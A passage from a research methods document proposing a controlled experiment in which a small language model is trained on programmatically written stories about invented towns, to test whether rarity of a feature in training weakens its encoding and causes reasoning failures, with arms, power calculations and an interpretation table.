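Unlike these two, *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) activates feature directions in a trained model to improve reasoning in languages with little training data, and uses matched random features as a control. It does not set how often the features occurred in training, and it limits its causal claims to interventions within a fixed trained model.

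### A proposed design with planted features

The numbers in this proposed design are illustrative. The experimenter trains a language model with 30 million parameters from scratch on 500 million tokens of simple stories, including planted short stories about travellers from 70 invented towns. Each town has 40 customs, such as wearing a grey sash or salting tea, and a market day that it shares with nine other towns. Each planted story shows two of the traveller's customs and then gives either the town's name or its market day. One planted feature is "this traveller comes from Orlen". A program writes the planted stories, so the experimenter knows exactly how often the feature occurs.

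Ten of Orlen's customs appear only in training stories that don't give the market day. The test stories use two of these customs and stop just before the market day. The network has to connect the customs to the day through the town, because they never appeared together in training. Guessing would be right one time in seven.

All the towns follow the same template, and the experimenter randomly chooses which ones to make rare, so rarity is unrelated to difficulty. The experimenter chooses again for each random seed. A pilot run with equally common towns should confirm that the network can answer the test stories, because a model this small might fail however common the towns are.

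The lottery picks seven target towns, one for each market day, so that making them rare doesn't change the network's default guess about the day. Each target town normally has 5,000 stories, and removal cuts this to 100. Removing all 5,000 would guarantee failure, since nothing else in the text reveals which customs belong to Orlen. With 100 stories, each custom still appears about five times.

### The arms

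Removal frees 34,300 places in the training data, 4,900 for each target town. Most of the arms differ only in what fills these places:

| Arm | Difference from the other arms |
|---|---|
| Untouched data | The original stories about the target towns fill the places |
| Feature data removed | Ordinary text fills the places |
| Equal random removal | The target stories stay, and fresh text replaces 34,300 randomly chosen ordinary texts |
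| Feature data restored | Newly written stories about the target towns fill the places |
| Placebo addition | Stories about seven other invented towns with the same market days fill the places |
| Representation restored | The networks are those of the removal arm, with the missing feature inserted at test time |

The restored stories differ from the deleted ones so that any recovery comes from the feature and not from something else in the deleted stories. This matters a great deal with natural text but little when a program writes all the stories.

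The last arm is the mediation test. Every arm includes 200 sentences per town of the form "Orlen holds its market on Tuesday", so that the deprived network's later layers get some training in using the feature. These sentences mention the town, so they weaken the removal slightly.

They also help to match the feature between networks that don't share coordinates. In each network, the experimenter finds a direction $v$ that separates stories naming Orlen from stories naming other towns. Let $s(x) = v \cdot a(x)$ be the reading for story $x$, $s_0$ its average for other towns and $s_1$ its average when the story names Orlen outright. The relative strength of the feature is

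$$r(x) = \frac{s(x) - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

The experimenter measures $r(x)$ in the untouched network and moves the deprived network's activation along its own $v$ until its relative strength matches that value. Since $r$ is a ratio, the two networks don't need the same coordinates. The experimenter has to do this for test stories about every town, not only Orlen.

If naming Orlen in a test story doesn't help the deprived network, its later layers can't use the feature, and we can learn little from restoring it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing such interventions with equally large changes in random directions. Another town's direction would be a stricter control. Overlap between feature directions is also a risk. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) finds, in a theorem and a small numerical example, that intervening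 on one feature distorts the output less when feature directions are almost at right angles, so the experimenter should report how far Orlen's direction overlaps with those of other towns.

Inserting the feature during training would let the later layers adapt to it, but it would introduce other problems. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) altered a representation during training by mixing activations between examples, and could not rule out side effects, including changes to the gradients and to the optimiser's running averages.

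### The outcomes

The experiment has three outcomes:

- **Encoding.** The experimenter fits a probe for Orlen on stories that use 30 of its customs and tests it on stories that use the other ten. A probe that simply learns the customs by itself will fail, so success requires the network to represent different customs of the same town in a similar way. Half of the probe's stories should concern Orlen in every arm, and an untrained network provides the baseline.
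- **Accuracy on inputs that need the feature.** This is the share of correct market days in test stories about the target towns.
- **Accuracy on inputs that do not.** This covers the other 63 towns and ordinary text. If it falls as well, the network has suffered general damage.

Test stories are very easy to generate, so the experiment should use many. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from chance alone is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 stories and less than 0.5 with 10,000.

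### Keeping tokens, exposures and steps apart

Deleting text usually means that the network either trains for fewer steps or sees the remaining texts more often. The proposed design avoids both problems by replacing each deleted text with an unused one of the same length, in the same place in the training order. This keeps the total number of tokens, the number of steps and the exposures to all other texts the same.

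The places should be spread evenly through training, because timing affects what a network retains. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted data into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They found that the model forgot much of the data that appeared only a few times, and that data from late in training had a disproportionate effect on the final model.

In another of their experiments, an algorithm measured the model's recall of certain invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they appeared to keep recall at a target level. This works well for finding how many exposures a fact needs. But it would ruin a test of coverage, because harder facts would get more examples and frequency would again depend on difficulty.

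Even with replacement, a feature's rate can't vary independently of everything else, because it equals the number of exposures divided by the total number of tokens. Three versions of the removal arm can show whether the count or the rate matters:

| Total tokens | Stories per target town | Stories per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 million | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 million | 200 | 0.2 |

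The other towns keep their usual rate in all three versions. In the toy calculation of learning time, the length of a feature's column depended only on the number of exposures, which is the rate multiplied by the training time. If the network is just late in learning Orlen, accuracy should therefore be similar in the two versions with 100 stories and higher in the one with 200. If the network drops Orlen because it is rarer than its competitors, accuracy should be similar in the two versions with the same rate.

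Repetition and variety need a separate comparison. Showing 100 stories ten times each gives as many exposures as showing 1,000 stories once each, but with less variety.

### How many runs

Networks trained on the same data differ with the random seed, so each arm needs several runs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds and $\delta$ the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs about

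$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. If $\sigma$ is 2 points and $\delta$ is 3, this gives 6.97, or seven runs. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the runs themselves, needs eight. Five arms need training, which makes 40 runs. A correction for making three main comparisons would raise the number per arm to about 11.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 2 points. If it were 4, each arm would need 28 runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public source of evidence on this spread, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training loss and ended up clearly worse. The paper plots the spread but doesn't give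 it in points, so estimating $\sigma$ for this design would require a pilot.

Average scores may also understate the variation in a single feature. In the same study, models with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the average of ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three runs, but scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The runs shared the first 90% of their training, so separate runs would probably differ more.

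Using the same seeds in every arm can help because it lets the experimenter compare runs that start from the same weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average accuracy without the treatment varied by 0.5 points over three seeds, while the gain from the treatment varied by only 0.2. On a grammar benchmark, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have given the wrong sign. The experimenter should also decide in advance how to handle failed runs, and should identify them by training loss rather than accuracy on the target towns.

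Training a model of the proposed size takes roughly $6 \times 30\text{ million} \times 500\text{ million} = 9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or less than an hour on one modern graphics processor. Repeating the training is much more expensive for larger models. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model suite that van der Wal and colleagues extended, estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million US dollars.

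### Randomising features within one run

An alternative that takes less compute is to plant 200 features in one network, suppress 100 chosen at random, and compare the two groups. If accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single run estimates the difference with a standard error of 1.4 points. One run can't show how much the result depends on the seed, so a few more are still necessary, each with a new random choice of features to suppress.

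The main weakness is interference, where suppressing one feature can change how well the network learns another. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that all the features in a run share the same weights, and that researchers have discussed this problem very little (*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, 2026).

Suppose the network scores 80% on every feature when none is rare, and suppressing one feature alone lowers its score to 70%. Suppressing half of the features may free enough capacity to raise the others to 84% and the suppressed ones to 72%. Comparing the two groups then gives an effect of 12 points, although suppressing a single feature lowers its score by only 10. Related features can cause the opposite error. If learning one feature helps the network learn others, suppressing half of them also lowers the scores of the rest, which makes the difference too small.

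Bordt and Pawelczyk define what it would take to avoid this. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ when the run includes the set of experiments $S$. The experiments are independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every set $T$ of other experiments, where the symbol means that the two sides have the same distribution. To check this before a long run, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continue training a partly trained model on the data of one experiment at a time and measure the outcomes of all the others. They found no dependence between their own ten experiments, which together altered 1.8% of the training data. The same check did detect dependence between benchmarks: training on the answers to an easy science exam raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points.

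They warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours or alter a large part of the data. Suppressing 100 similar features could do both. A brief check may also miss competition for capacity that develops only over a full training run.

A safer design would vary the share of suppressed features between runs, for example 5%, 25% and 50%, and measure accuracy on the features that stay common in every run. If that accuracy changes as the share rises, there is interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) develops a statistical test for experiments of this form. It recommends using the change in each unit's outcome between experiments, because this removes variation that the outcomes share.

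### Natural features

The same protocol can test natural features such as death threats or burglary, but the experimenter no longer controls their difficulty. One solution is to train a pilot model on equal numbers of examples of many features and pair features that are about equally hard for it to learn. The experimenter then chooses at random which feature in each pair to remove. Several SAEs and a hand-checked sample can help find examples of each feature.

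Rathi and Radford's filtering can remove a feature in two ways without deleting the text around it. The first keeps the relevant tokens in the input but doesn't train the network to predict them. The surrounding text stays coherent, but the network may still learn to represent the feature. The second replaces the tokens with a marker, which prevents the network from learning the feature from them but leaves gaps in the text.

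Fine-tuning an existing model on altered data would cost less, but König and colleagues warn that this can measure a different effect. For example, models memorise more when fine-tuned over several passes than when pretrained with a single pass, so fine-tuning exaggerates the risk that they leak private data. In this experiment, the existing model may already encode the feature.

König and colleagues note that experiments on small models alone can't show that the results hold for larger ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models of four sizes. Even the smallest, with 179 million parameters, could answer some questions about inserted facts, but mathematical reasoning appeared only in those with at least 546 million. The experimenter should therefore repeat at least the untouched and removal arms with a larger model.

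### Reading the results

The table gives the conclusion each pattern would support. "Falls" means the value is lower in the removal arm than after equal random removal. Except in the last row, accuracy on inputs that don't need the feature stays the same.

| Accuracy on target towns | Encoding | What restores accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | New target stories and the restored representation, but not placebo stories | Supports the full claim: rarity weakens the encoding, which causes at least part of the failure |
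| Falls | Falls | New target stories and naming the town, but not the restored representation | Rarity causes the failure, but the weak encoding probably does not, provided that the direction captures the feature |
| Falls | Falls | New target stories only | Undecided, because the later layers can't use the feature |
| Falls | Unchanged | New target stories | Refutes the proposed mechanism: rarity causes failure without weakening the encoding |
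| Falls | Either | Placebo stories as well as target stories | The network needed more stories of this kind, not this particular feature |
| Unchanged | Falls | Nothing to restore | Refutes the second link at this frequency: weaker encoding did no harm |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing to restore | Refutes the claim at this frequency |
| Falls, as does accuracy on other inputs | Either | Any | General damage may explain the failure |

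A result shouldn't be called "unchanged" just because the difference isn't statistically significant. With eight runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the measured difference. A measured difference of zero would therefore rule out an effect of 3 points. A measured fall of 1.5 points wouldn't be statistically significant either, but its interval would still include a fall of 3 points.

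The representation arm needs a larger effect than the others because it measures the fraction of the lost accuracy that restoration recovers. If removal lowers accuracy by 3 points with a standard error of 1, that fraction is too uncertain to interpret. The same standard error matters much less if removal lowers accuracy by 30 points. The experimenter should use the pilot to find a frequency at which removal lowers accuracy substantially, and decide before the main runs how much recovery would count as support.

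Results may also differ between planted and natural features. If removing examples lowers accuracy only on the planted features, the model may have learned the natural ones from related text or from examples that the removal missed. If it lowers accuracy only on the natural features, the deleted texts may have contained something useful besides the feature. Newly written examples would help test this because, if so, they should restore less of the lost accuracy than the original texts do.
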